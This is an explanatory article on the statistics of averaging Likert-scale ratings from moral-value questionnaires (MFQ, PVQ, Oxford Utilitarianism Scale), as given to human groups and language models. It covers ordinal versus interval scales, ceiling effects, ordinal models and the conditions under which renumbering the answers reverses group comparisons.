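# Treating Likert-scale moral ratings as interval data in human and language-model value surveys

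## Likert ratings of moral values and what averaging them assumes

A Likert item is a statement that people rate by choosing from a few ordered categories, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Psychologists and survey researchers use sets of these items to measure moral values. They number the categories, add or average the numbers, and compare the results across individuals, political groups, countries and, more recently, language models. The average scores for each value in the questionnaire together form a value profile.

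Answers on a Likert scale are ordinal data, which have a known order but unknown spacing. Someone who picks "strongly agree" agrees more than someone who picks "agree", but the answers don't show how much more. Researchers who compare averages treat the answers as interval data, which assumes that equal differences between the numbers represent equal differences in agreement. Methodologists have argued since at least the 1940s about whether this is justified.

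### Three questionnaires and their scores

Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008), or MFQ-30, is based on moral foundations theory. Zangari, Greco and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* that the theory traces moral judgment to innate intuitions that each culture then shapes, and sorts these intuitions into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (or purity). In the first half of the questionnaire, respondents rate how relevant considerations such as "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally" are when they judge right and wrong, from 0 ("not at all relevant") to 5 ("extremely relevant"). In the second half, they rate their agreement with sentences such as "Compassion for those who are suffering is the most crucial virtue", again from 0 to 5. A person's score on each foundation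 is the sum of six answers, three from each half, so it ranges from 0 to 30. Politically moderate Americans score 20.2 on care and 12.6 on purity on average.

The two halves of the questionnaire use the same numbers with different labels. A 2 means "slightly relevant" in the first half and "slightly disagree" in the second, but either answer adds two points to the total.

The successor, MFQ-2, covers six foundations. Its developers wrote a new pool of items. In the first study of *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), they gave these items and the old questionnaire to 840 people in the United States and India. They later tested the new items in 25 populations. Respondents choose one of five categories for how well each statement describes them, and a foundation's score is the average of its six answers.

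Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) asks respondents to read short portraits of people and mark how much each person is like them, in six categories from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". One portrait describes someone who thinks it important to be rich and wants expensive things. The European Social Survey uses a version with 21 portraits for ten values. According to the scoring instructions from GESIS, a German social science institute, researchers reverse the numbers so that 6 means most important, then average the ratings of the two portraits for each value (three for universalism). In the 2012 round, which surveyed 54,673 people in 29 countries, the portrait about riches averaged 3.10 overall and 2.70 in Germany.

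The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale is shorter still. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) describes its nine statements, which people rate from 1 to 7. Five concern impartial beneficence, the readiness to make personal sacrifices for the greater good. Four concern instrumental harm, the readiness to hurt some people to help a greater number. One of these four is that innocent people must sometimes die as "collateral damage" if that saves more lives overall. Researchers average each group separately, and the 282 lay people in the original study averaged 3.65 for beneficence and 3.31 for harm. The original instructions label only 1, 4 and 7, so respondents must decide for themselves what a 3 or a 6 means.

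### Ordinal and interval scales

The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens made the terms "ordinal" and "interval" standard. A British scientific committee had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, without reaching agreement. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed classifying scales by which changes to their numbers lose no information.

On an ordinal scale, the numbers $x$ can be replaced by $x' = f(x)$ for any increasing function $f$, because this keeps their order. Stevens's classic example is the hardness of minerals. An interval scale allows only $x' = ax + b$ (with $a$ positive to preserve the order), which changes the size of the unit and the position of zero. Fahrenheit and Celsius temperatures are related this way, so if one month is warmer on average than another in Fahrenheit, it is also warmer on average in Celsius.

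When ratings are ordinal, which of two groups has the higher mean can depend on the numbers assigned to the answers. Suppose five people in one group all answer "disagree", and in a second group two answer "strongly disagree" and three answer "neutral". With the usual numbers from 1 to 5, the means are 2.0 and 2.2, so the second group seems to agree more. But Totterdell (2019), in *Ordinal Models Likert Scale Data*, points out that one could equally justify the numbers 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7, on the view that the "strongly" categories lie further out. The means are then 3.0 and 2.8, so the first group seems to agree more. The second group has the higher median under both numberings.

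Stevens wrote that, strictly, means and standard deviations should not be used with ordinal scales, which included most of the scales psychologists used. But he allowed the practice "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often leads to fruitful results, and he saw no good purpose in outlawing it. He warned that such means are in error to the extent that the successive intervals on the scale are unequal in size. The error is therefore a matter of degree, and its size is partly an empirical question about each questionnaire.

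### From a judgment to a number

Asking whether the intervals on a Likert scale are equal presupposes a continuum that they divide. A person's position on this continuum is the strength of their judgment about a statement, from complete rejection to complete conviction. Statisticians call this position a latent variable because nobody else can observe it. Four thresholds, the points at which a respondent moves from one answer category to the next, divide the continuum into five intervals labeled from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The person reports only the label of the interval that contains their position.

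In symbols, if $Y^\star$ is the position and the thresholds are $\tau_1 < \tau_2 < \tau_3 < \tau_4$, the respondent gives answer $k$ exactly when

$$\tau_{k-1} < Y^\star \le \tau_k ,$$

where $\tau_0$ and $\tau_5$ stand for the two infinite ends of the road. Nothing in this rule spaces the thresholds evenly. Whoever numbers the answers 1 to 5 and takes a mean has added the spacing.

Averaging can distort differences between groups even when the thresholds between answers are evenly spaced. In one of Totterdell's examples, the thresholds sit at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the judgments in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Groups centred on 0, 1 and 2 have expected average ratings of 3.00, 3.93 and 4.62, so two equal shifts in judgment produce differences of 0.93 and 0.69. The second difference is smaller because the top category has no upper limit, and people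 whose judgments move further above 1.5 still answer 5.

The underlying continuous scale is itself a hypothesis. Totterdell finds it appealing for attitude ratings but less natural for some other ordered answers. Still, it gives "equal steps" a definite meaning and shows where else a comparison of averages can go wrong.

### What a comparison of averages takes for granted

*Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) reports the scores of 1,282 Norwegians who filled in the questionnaire in 2021. The Norwegian version numbers the answers 1 to 6 instead of 0 to 5, which adds six points to each foundation's total. Stevens's rule for interval scales permits this change, and subtracting six points undoes it. After the subtraction, the Norwegians average 14.0 on purity, compared with 12.6 for politically moderate Americans. Concluding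 from this 1.4-point gap that the Norwegians care more about purity requires three assumptions.

If 23% of the Norwegians had answered one category higher on each of the six items, their average total would have risen by 1.4 points. Adding up the answers counts every one-category move as one point, wherever it falls on the scale. On the agreement items, a move from 2 to 3 takes a person from "slightly disagree" to "slightly agree", whereas a move from 4 to 5 strengthens existing agreement from "moderately" to "strongly". These moves may be equally large, but the scoring rule is not evidence that they are.

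Averaging Likert ratings assumes that everyone uses the same thresholds between answers. Two people who hold a judgment equally strongly can give different answers if one of them reserves "extremely relevant" for rare cases. Between countries, these anchoring differences can come from translation as well as habit. If the Norwegian phrase *ekstremt relevant* sounds a little milder than its English counterpart, Norwegians will choose the top category more readily, which will raise their averages even if their moral concern is the same.

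Averaging assumes that answers follow the content of the statements. Some people, however, have a response style, meaning that they lean towards agreeing, or towards the end points or the middle of the scale, whatever the statement. The MFQ-30 offers little protection against this, since every scored answer counts in the same direction and a tendency to choose high numbers therefore raises all five foundation scores at once. It has two unscored check items, one on whether it matters morally that someone was good at maths and one on whether it is better to do good than to do bad. These catch people who are not paying attention, but a careful reader who leans mildly towards agreement can pass both. For the PVQ, GESIS recommends correcting for differences in scale use by centring, which means subtracting each respondent's own mean rating.

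A general tendency to choose high numbers cannot fully explain the Norwegian ratings. On the common numbering, the Norwegians are about half a point above the American moderates on care and fairness, and about half a point below them on loyalty and authority. The purity gap could still come from uneven steps between response options, a shift in the thresholds of the purity items, or a real difference in values, and the totals would look the same in each case.

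### The dispute over means

The best-known modern exchange took place in medical education, where teachers use Likert items to collect students' opinions. Jamieson (2004), in *Likert Scales*, complained that researchers routinely reported means and standard deviations for such data without justifying it. Following standard textbooks, Jamieson recommended reporting medians, modes or the percentage in each category, and using non-parametric tests, most of which work with the rank order of the answers. Opinion data also tend to be skewed or polarized, and a mean describes neither shape well. Jamieson ends by borrowing an earlier critique's point that the average of "fair" and "good" is not "fair-and-a-half", even if the two words are assigned whole numbers.

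In *Resolving the 50-year debate around using and misusing Likert scales* (2008), Carifio and Perla replied that Jamieson had confused Likert items with Likert scales. An item is a single statement, while a scale is a collection of related items whose answers the researcher adds up, as Likert prescribed. They conceded that researchers should analyse a single item only very rarely. But they argued that a scale has properties its items lack, as a molecule has properties its atoms lack, and that it yields interval data, particularly if it has at least eight reasonably related items.

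Summing or averaging items allows finer distinctions. A single PVQ portrait can take six values, the average of two portraits eleven, and an MFQ-30 foundation total 31. Using more items also lets quirks of individual wordings cancel out. But the possible scores can still be unevenly spaced. If respondents find the top category hard to reach on every item, the summed scale will be stretched at the top too. Carifio and Perla's evidence that the format produces interval data consists of two studies that Carifio published in the 1970s on students' vocational and career preferences. The moral questionnaires also have fewer items per scale than Carifio and Perla's rule of thumb calls for: a PVQ value has two or three, an Oxford subscale four or five, and an MFQ-30 foundation six.

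Carifio and Perla's other argument concerns parametric tests such as the t-test and the F-test, which compare means and, in their textbook form, assume that the data follow a bell curve. They cite simulations, reviewed by Glass and colleagues in 1972, in which the F-test still worked when the data violated its assumptions, unless the violation was extreme. They add that rank-based tests more often miss weak effects. Geoff Norman made the same argument in 2010, citing studies since the 1930s in which parametric methods worked on small samples, skewed data and Likert answers.

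In this argument, "robust" refers only to error rates, mainly the false-alarm rate. If two groups do not differ, a test at the usual 5% level should report a difference about 5% of the time. Fayers (2011), in *Alphas, betas and skewy distributions*, agreed with most of what Norman wrote but pointed out that a test can keep the expected false-alarm rate and still miss many real differences if the analyst ignores the shape of the data.

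Neither error rate bears on what the mean refers to. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* also separates Stevens's concerns about measurement from the statistical assumptions of a test. If the two groups of five from the earlier example had 500 people each, with the same proportions of answers, a t-test on the numbers 1 to 5 would find the second group higher, and a t-test on the numbers 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 would find it lower. Both differences would be far larger than chance would explain. Both tests would be right that the groups answer differently, but no study of error rates can establish which group agrees more. The reply therefore doesn't resolve Jamieson's objection on this point, at least for comparisons in which the groups spread their answers differently.

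Some of the methods recommended for ordinal data also assume equal intervals. Jamieson lists Spearman's rank correlation among the proper tools for such data, but Stevens had already noted that rank correlation assumes equal intervals between successive ranks. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, add that the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard non-parametric choice for paired answers, begins by subtracting one answer from the other, which makes sense only if the steps are equal. They trace much of the confusion to the terms "metric" and "parametric". A metric model treats the category numbers as interval data, while a parametric model assumes a particular shape of distribution. Ordinal models are parametric but not metric, since they estimate the thresholds between categories instead of fixing them in advance.

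Researchers reportedly now largely agree that metric models, which treat ratings as interval data, do not suit single items. They still disagree about summed scales, and Liddell and Kruschke are among those who reject metric models there too. In a random sample of 94 papers from the 2024 meeting of CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, Syiem and Velloso counted 71 analyses of variance and 84 t-tests on ordinal data, but only ten uses of the ordinal models they recommend. Sullivan and Artino, in the *Journal of Graduate Medical Education*, make the more modest proposal that papers show how many people chose each answer and not report means to the second decimal place.

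Researchers now give the same questionnaires to language models. Marraffini and colleagues gave the Oxford scale to fifteen models, and Andersen and Dichas gave the Norwegian MFQ-30 to six. They sum and average the models' answers as they would a person's, and compare the results with human means.

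## How averages of ratings misstate differences between groups

How far an average rating misstates a group's judgments depends on where those judgments lie on the latent scale and how widely they spread. To calculate the error, statisticians usually assume that the judgments follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Its mean $\mu$ is the centre of the group's judgments, and its standard deviation $\sigma$ (SD) measures how much members differ. Together with the thresholds, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ determine the group's expected average rating.

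### From the bell curve to the average rating

The probability of an answer is the area under the bell curve between two neighbouring thresholds. In *Ordinal Predicted Variable*, an online chapter that reworks examples from a textbook by John Kruschke, the formula is

$$P(Y=k)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_k-\mu}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_{k-1}-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point $z$ standard deviations above its mean.

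One could multiply each probability by its category number and add up the results, but there is a shorter route. A person's rating equals 1 plus the number of thresholds that their judgment exceeds. Someone who exceeds none of the four thresholds answers 1, and someone who exceeds all of them answers 5. The expected number of thresholds exceeded is the sum of the probabilities of exceeding each one, so

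$$E[Y]=1+\sum_{k=1}^{4}P(Y^\star>\tau_k)=1+\sum_{k=1}^{4}\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-\tau_k}{\sigma}\right).$$

Every term contains $\sigma$, so the average rating depends on the spread of the judgments as well as their mean. Suppose the thresholds are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, so that each judgment is rounded to the nearest whole number on the scale. A group with a latent mean of 4 then averages 4.00 if its SD is 0.5, 3.93 if it is 1, and 3.67 if it is 2. The average falls because, as the spread widens, judgments far above the top threshold are still recorded as 5, while those far below the mean receive lower ratings. Spread has no effect on the average only when the latent mean is exactly 3, because the changes in either direction then cancel out.

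### Comparing groups with different spreads

Suppose two groups answer with these same thresholds. Group A has a latent mean of 4.0 and an SD of 0.5, so its members largely agree. Group B has a higher latent mean, 4.3, but an SD of 2.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (latent mean 4.0) | 0% | 0% | 16% | 68% | 16% | 4.00 |
| Group B (latent mean 4.3) | 8% | 10% | 16% | 20% | 46% | 3.85 |

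Group A has the higher average rating although group B has the higher latent mean. About 27% of group B have judgments above 5.5 and would have answered 6 or more on a longer scale, but here they answer 5. Only 3% have judgments below 0.5, and they answer 1. The scale therefore lowers far more of group B's ratings than it raises, which reduces the group's average, while almost nobody in group A is affected.

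A larger sample doesn't correct this. With 1,000 people in each group, a t-test would show a significantly higher mean for group A in about nine out of ten studies. The methods Jamieson preferred do better. Both medians are 4, and a rank-based comparison puts group B higher, because a randomly chosen member of B gives a higher answer than a randomly chosen member of A 42% of the time and a lower one 35% of the time.

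Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, call this kind of reversal an inversion. They also describe false alarms, in which the averages differ but the latent means do not, and misses, in which the averages fail to show a real latent difference. Both occur if we change group A's latent mean and keep its SD at 0.5. With a latent mean of 4.3, the same as group B's, group A averages 4.29 and appears to agree much more than group B, which is a false alarm. With a latent mean of 3.85, group A averages 3.85, the same as group B, although its latent mean is 0.45 lower, which is a miss. For latent means between these two values, the averages put the groups in the wrong order.

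The example assumes that the latent mean is the right quantity to compare. Group B has more people than group A at both ends of the scale, so one could also say that neither group simply agrees more. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) take this view of distributions that cross in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*. Numbering the answers differently can also reverse the order of such groups, as the next section explains.

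### Ceiling effects and false interactions

If two groups have the same spread and the same thresholds, the one with the higher latent mean always has the higher expected rating, but the difference in average ratings can misstate the size of the latent difference. With the thresholds used here, Totterdell's three groups, each with an SD of 1, have latent means of 3, 4 and 5 and average ratings of 3.00, 3.93 and 4.62. Groups with latent means of 6 and 7 would average 4.93 and 4.99. Raising the latent mean from 3 to 4 therefore adds 0.93 to the average rating, while raising it from 6 to 7 adds only 0.07. This loss of sensitivity near the top of the scale is called a ceiling effect, and the same loss near the bottom is called a floor effect.

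Ceiling effects can lead researchers to report a false interaction. In an interaction, the effect of one thing depends on another, as when a charity appeal changes one group's views more than another's. Suppose an appeal raises everyone's latent judgment about a duty to help strangers by exactly one unit. One group starts at a latent mean of 3 and the other at 4. Their average ratings rise by 0.93 and 0.69, so the appeal appears to work about a third better on the first group. If researchers surveyed about 440 people from each group without the appeal and another 440 from each with it, they would have an 80% chance of finding this false interaction statistically significant.

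Moral questionnaires can understate differences between groups because they include statements that almost everyone endorses. Two groups might differ by the same latent amount on care and on purity. If both groups strongly endorse care, most of their members will already be near the top of the scale, and the averages will show a smaller gap on care than on purity. A reader would wrongly conclude that purity divides the groups more. On the MFQ-30, politically moderate Americans average about 3.4 out of 5 per care item and 2.1 per purity item. These averages leave room for differences on care to show, but less than on purity, and groups that score higher on care have even less room.

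In 2008, Schnall reported that people who had seen words related to cleanliness judged moral transgressions less harshly than people who had seen neutral words. A later team repeated the study with the same materials and found no difference. The new participants gave higher ratings overall, with many choosing the top of the ten-point scale, and Schnall argued that this had hidden the effect.

*Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect* (Šimkovic and Träuble, 2019) reviews the reanalyses that followed. One researcher simulated ratings with a similar ceiling and found that a t-test would still have had a 70% to 84% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. A Tobit model analysis, which allows for values cut off at a limit, found no significant effect, and a comparison of quantiles also pointed to no effect. The ceiling therefore seems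 a weak explanation for the failed replication. But the researchers disagreed about how to measure its impact, and all accepted that t-tests and analyses of variance are problematic when there is a ceiling.

In simulations by Šimkovic and Träuble, bias and uncertainty generally grew with the ceiling or floor effect, though in some cases the biased conclusions became more certain. In designs with two factors, the ceiling or floor effect hid real interactions as well as the effects of single factors. The F-test also misidentified such effects in several cases, whether or not there was a strong ceiling. Rank-based tests performed best on discrete data such as ratings, although Šimkovic and Träuble showed that a model designed around the measurement problem could do better.

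### Standardized differences

Researchers often report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation, to compare results from different scales. Dividing by the standard deviation corrects only part of the ceiling effect. As average ratings approach the top of the scale, the ratings bunch together, so the standard deviation shrinks along with the difference between means. In the example with an SD of 1, each one-unit step has a true *d* of 1, but the *d* calculated from the ratings is 0.96 from 3 to 4, 0.88 from 4 to 5, and 0.63 from 5 to 6.

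Dividing by the standard deviation (SD) can also create differences that the raw averages don't show. In *Under my umbrella*, Fünderich, Beinhauer and Renkewitz (2025) show how the ends of a rating scale limit the SD. On a scale from 0 to 6, the SD can be as high as 3 when the mean is in the middle, but it must be zero when the mean is 0 or 6, because everyone gave the same answer. In one of their examples, two groups differ by 2 points and each has an SD of 1.5, so *d* is 1.33. If everyone in the higher group chooses 6 and the other group's SD stays the same, the same 2-point difference gives a *d* of 1.89.

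The limit also affects statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real difference. With 192 people in total, a t-test has at least about 80% power to detect a difference between means of 5.5 and 6. For the same half-point difference between 3 and 3.5, power can fall below 25% if people's answers are polarized enough. These are worst cases, but they show that the chance of detecting a given raw difference can depend on where it falls on the scale.

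Fünderich and colleagues found signs of the problem in a large multi-site replication project that included a moral vignette by Knobe. In the vignette, a company's vice president accepts that a new policy will have a side effect on the environment. Some participants read that the effect was harmful and others that it was helpful, and all rated how intentional it was. Sites with larger rating differences between the two versions tended to have smaller standard deviations (a correlation of −0.78). Standardizing the differences can therefore make the sites look less consistent than the raw differences do.

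### Liddell and Kruschke's evidence

Liddell and Kruschke looked at all the articles mentioning "Likert" in three leading psychology journals: the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*. Every article that analysed ordinal data used a metric model. There were 68 such articles, according to the online tutorial *Ordinal Models*.

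Liddell and Kruschke showed that metric models can systematically produce false alarms, misses and inversions, and that the same errors affect interactions and trends in regression. A graph in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018) plots the average rating against the latent mean and SD, and marks pairs of groups that illustrate each error. The tutorial also lists distorted effect sizes. These findings don't establish how many of the 68 articles reached wrong conclusions, since a metric model can also give the right answer.

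Kruschke and Liddell's best-known example uses online star ratings of films to compare a metric analysis with an ordered-probit model, an ordinal model that assumes a bell curve. Their notebook *Ordinal Data Analysis* (2018) applies the model to 36 films and places the thresholds between star ratings at 1.5, 2.25, 3.09 and 4.5, with the outer two fixed by convention. On this latent scale, the four-star category is almost twice as wide as the two-star category, so the steps between stars are not equal.

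The notebook prints the star counts for a few of the films, two of which show how the models can disagree. The latent means in the table come from fitting a bell curve to the outer thresholds. For *Miss Sloane*, 15% of the curve must lie below 1.5 and 34% below 4.5.

| Film | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Average | Latent mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Miss Sloane* | 15% | 5% | 4% | 10% | 66% | 4.07 | about 6.5 |
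| *The Infiltrator* | 4% | 5% | 12% | 31% | 48% | 4.14 | about 4.4 |

*The Infiltrator* has a slightly higher average rating than *Miss Sloane*, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. But *Miss Sloane* has a much higher latent mean, because only a very wide bell curve centred far to the right would put so many people in both the one-star and five-star categories.

For other pairs, the t-test and the ordinal model both show a clear difference, but in opposite directions. Kruschke's blog post *Which movie (treatment, group) is better?* (2018) presents one such pair from the published article, and *Ordinal Models* gives figures for another. In the second pair, the t-test puts film 10 above film 5 by 0.14 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.23. The ordinal model puts film 10 below film 5 by 0.20, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.31. Neither interval includes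 zero, so a researcher using either method alone would have reported a clear difference.

In *Don't treat ordinal data as metric* (2018), Kruschke repeated the analysis of 30 films with a Bayesian metric model that had the same structure as the ordinal one. The two models still ranked the films quite differently, so the disagreement does not come from comparing a traditional test with a Bayesian model.

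Kruschke argues for trusting the ordinal model because it fits the data much better than the metric model. The ordinal model reproduces the uneven pattern of star ratings, while the metric model fits a smooth bell curve to the star numbers. But a good fit to the five categories is weak evidence about judgments beyond the top threshold. For *Miss Sloane*, the estimated mean lies two units above that threshold, where all judgments produce the same rating. The estimate depends on the assumption that all the viewers belong to one bell curve. If the film had separate groups of admirers and detractors, a single latent mean would not describe either group.

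A reader of the blog raised a related objection. In the published example, film 6 differs from film 5 mostly in having four-star ratings in place of one-star ratings, yet its latent mean is lower. Kruschke replied that the latent mean should not be the only guide to a film's quality, since the standard deviation shows how consistently viewers reacted. He added that people choose which films to rate, which makes the results "really hard to interpret". The films are good evidence that the choice of model can reverse a conclusion, but poorer evidence about which film viewers preferred.

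They also don't show how often such reversals happen. *Ordinal Models* says that its pair of films was cherry-picked and that the rate in real research is unknown. *Development of the SWB-HL*, a study of a well-being questionnaire for older adults with hearing loss, provides a less selective comparison. It ran 173 people's answers to 18 five-point items through Liddell and Kruschke's code. The item means under the two models had a correlation of 0.92, which is close agreement overall, but individual items could still be ranked differently.

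### Why averaging several items does not cure the problem

Averaging several items reduces random noise, but the expected average is still the average of the items' expected ratings. Suppose groups A and B answer six items, all with the thresholds used above. If group A's expected rating is 4.00 on every item and group B's is 3.85, their expected six-item averages are also 4.00 and 3.85. Using more items gives the researcher a more precise estimate of the same wrong difference, 0.15, and so more confidence in it.

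Liddell and Kruschke conclude that averaging several ordinal measurements neither solves nor reduces the problem of treating them as interval data. Carifio and Perla's comparison of a scale to a molecule does not remove this problem, because if the top rating on every item is too low to express people's views, the average will be too low as well.

Items that differ in how hard they are to endorse can reduce the distortion. Suppose three of the six items are easier, with all their thresholds two units lower, and three are harder, with thresholds two units higher. Group A now averages 3.50 and group B 3.61. The groups are in the right order because the harder items separate people with strong judgments from people with very strong ones, but the gap is still only 0.11, compared with a latent difference of 0.3. For a value such as care, a survey would need to add statements that only strongly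 committed people accept, such as ones that demand a large personal sacrifice, rather than more statements praising compassion.

### When the averages are nearly right

Averages work best when the groups have similar spreads. If groups with bell-curve distributions have equal spreads and share the same thresholds, their averages fall in the right order even when the thresholds are unevenly spaced. A researcher can then be fairly confident about which group agrees more, apart from sampling error, but equal spreads are not enough to establish how much more it agrees or whether the gap is wider on one value than on another.

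Differences in average ratings are closest to the latent differences near the middle of the scale, provided that the thresholds there are about evenly spaced. With an SD of 1 and the thresholds used above, latent means of 2.5 and 3.5 give average ratings of 2.52 and 3.48, so the difference in averages is 96% of the latent difference. Differences in spread also distort the comparison less there, because widening a distribution in the middle of the scale pushes similar numbers of people towards each end.

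More categories help when they extend the scale. *Ordinal Predicted Variable* includes a seven-category example with thresholds one unit apart, a latent mean of 4 and an SD of 1.5. The ratings' mean of 4.0 and SD of 1.47 almost exactly match the latent values. If the latent mean rises to 5, the expected average rises by 0.94. On a five-category scale with the same SD and thresholds from 1.5 to 4.5, a one-unit rise from the middle adds only 0.79. Dividing the same range into finer categories would not help in this way, because the top threshold would stay in place. Seven categories also don't help a group near the end of the scale. In another example from the chapter, the latent mean is 1 and the SD is 2.5, but the expected average is about 2.

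Averages are less likely to misstate group differences on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale than on a questionnaire full of widely accepted virtues, because the scale has seven categories and lay people's averages on both of its subscales are fairly close to the midpoint of 4. Averages alone still would not show whether one group's members are more divided than another's.

Comparing the spreads is also hard, because the ends of the scale distort standard deviations too. Two groups with the same latent SD of 1 and latent means of 3 and 5 have rating SDs of 1.01 and 0.63. The second group's ratings vary less because the scale has no higher answers for its members to choose, not because they agree more. In *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models*, Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022) make this point about ratings of words, noting that low standard deviations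 at the ends of a scale may reflect floor and ceiling effects rather than agreement among raters. Ratings also depend on where the thresholds lie. In their simulations, the same latent value of 2.5 became a rating of 3, 4 or 5 under different threshold patterns.

Liddell and Kruschke therefore warn that there is no sure way to detect these errors while treating the ratings as ordinary numbers. The counts in each category can reveal an obvious ceiling or a split group, but a researcher has to fit an ordinal model to find out whether it gives the same answer as the average.

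## Which conclusions survive a different numbering of the answers

Under Stevens's rule for ordinal scales, a researcher may replace the numbers 1 to 5 with any others that keep the answers in order (an order-preserving recoding). A conclusion that holds under every such recoding requires no assumption about the size of the steps between answers. Economists who study happiness surveys have worked out which conclusions hold under every recoding, and how uneven the steps must be to overturn the others.

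### Comparing groups at every cut

A five-category scale can be cut in four places: between 1 and 2, between 2 and 3, and so on. At each cut, one can compare the shares of two groups that answer above it. The difference between the groups' average ratings is a weighted sum of these comparisons:

$$\bar{y}_B-\bar{y}_A=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} g_k\,(S_{B,k}-S_{A,k}),$$

where $K$ is the number of categories, $S_{B,k}$ is the share of group B that answers above category $k$, and $g_k$ is the distance between the numbers for categories $k$ and $k+1$. With the usual numbering, every $g_k$ is 1.

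Recoding changes the distances $g_k$ but keeps them all positive. So if group B has at least as large a share above every cut, and a larger share above at least one, it has the higher average under every recoding. Statisticians call this stochastic dominance. If B is ahead at one cut and behind at another, a researcher can reverse which group has the higher average by making one of the distances large enough.

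Suppose everyone in group A answers 4, while 40% of group B answer 3 and 60% answer 5. The averages are 4.0 and 4.2.

| Cut | Group A above | Group B above | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 2 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Between 2 and 3 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Between 3 and 4 | 100% | 60% | −40 points |
| Between 4 and 5 | 0% | 60% | +60 points |

Group B's share of ratings of 4 or 5 is 0.4 lower than group A's, but its share of 5s is 0.6 higher. With equal steps between ratings, group B's average is therefore higher by −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2. The averages are equal if the step from 3 to 4 is one and a half times as wide as the step from 4 to 5. For example, both groups average 4.22 with the codes 1, 2.02, 3.04, 4.22 and 5. If the step from 3 to 4 is any wider relative to the step from 4 to 5, group A has the higher average.

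Renumbering the answers can also reverse the ranking of the previous section's two groups with unequal spreads. The group with the wider spread had the lower average, but it has more people in the top category. If the top answer counts as 6 instead of 5, that group averages 4.31 and the other averages 4.16.

Real surveys contain both patterns. Schnuerch and colleagues reanalysed two waves of a survey on President Trump's 2017 order restricting immigration from several mostly Muslim countries. At every cut, the share of people answering above it was lower in the second wave, by between 2 and 10 percentage points, so agreement fell in this sample under any numbering. Small samples can hide or create a crossing by chance, so they also compared statistical models of the population. The data favoured a model with stochastic dominance over one with no change by about 5 to 1.

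Schnuerch and colleagues' other example is a March 2020 poll in which Americans rated how Trump and their state officials were handling the coronavirus. Trump received slightly more "excellent" ratings (24% against 21%) but far fewer ratings of at least "good" (49% against 70%). The researchers conclude that it makes little sense to discuss which of them people rated higher overall. This conflict disappears when Republicans and Democrats are considered separately, because Republicans rated Trump higher at every cutoff and Democrats rated him lower at every cutoff.

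This conclusion may be too strict. Trump's average overtakes the state officials' average only if the step from "good" to "excellent" is about fifteen times as wide as each of the other two steps. In the worked example, a step one and a half times as wide as its neighbour was enough to reverse the order. Stochastic dominance treats these cases alike, although few people would find them equally worrying.

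### Bond and Lang's theorem

Happiness surveys often offer only three answers, such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". Each answer covers a range, so people who give the same answer can differ in how happy they are. Bond and Lang (2014) argue in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* that researchers who want to compare average happiness, rather than average answers, therefore have to make assumptions about the latent scale, including the parts beyond the outer thresholds.

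The usual tool is the ordered-probit model. Suppose it gives two groups latent means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$. If the standard deviations differ, the cumulative curves of the two groups cross exactly once, at

$$u^\ast=\frac{m_2 s_1-m_1 s_2}{s_1-s_2}.$$

On one side of this point, the group with the lower mean is ahead. Bond and Lang prove that one can then always reverse the order of the means by stretching the latent scale. To do so, one picks a point on that side, beyond both the crossing and the outermost threshold, and multiplies all distances past it by a constant. Nobody moves to a different answer category, so the stretched scale fits the survey answers exactly as well as the original. But the differences on that side now count for more, and with a large enough constant they outweigh all the others.

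A smoother way to do this is to replace each latent value $u$ with $e^{cu}$, where $c$ is a positive number. This turns a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ into a lognormal distribution, which has a long right tail and the mean

$$e^{c\mu+\frac{1}{2}c^2\sigma^2}.$$

As $c$ grows, the term with $\sigma^2$ grows faster than the term with $\mu$, so the group with the wider spread eventually has the higher mean. If that group started with the higher mean, the transformation $-e^{-cu}$ stretches the lower end of the scale instead and eventually gives that group the lower mean.

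The problem that affects averages can therefore affect ordinal models too. In the previous section's example, the group with the wider spread had the higher latent mean, but the transformation $-e^{-cu}$ reverses this order once $c$ exceeds 0.16. At that value, each one-unit step on the latent scale becomes about 15% narrower than the one below it. The latent means gave the "right" order only because the example fixed the latent scale in advance.

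Analysts often avoid the crossing by assuming that all groups have the same spread. Bond and Lang argue that this assumption has no basis, and that in large samples the estimated spreads are almost never identical. In the journal version (2019), they reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research with transformations they considered plausible.

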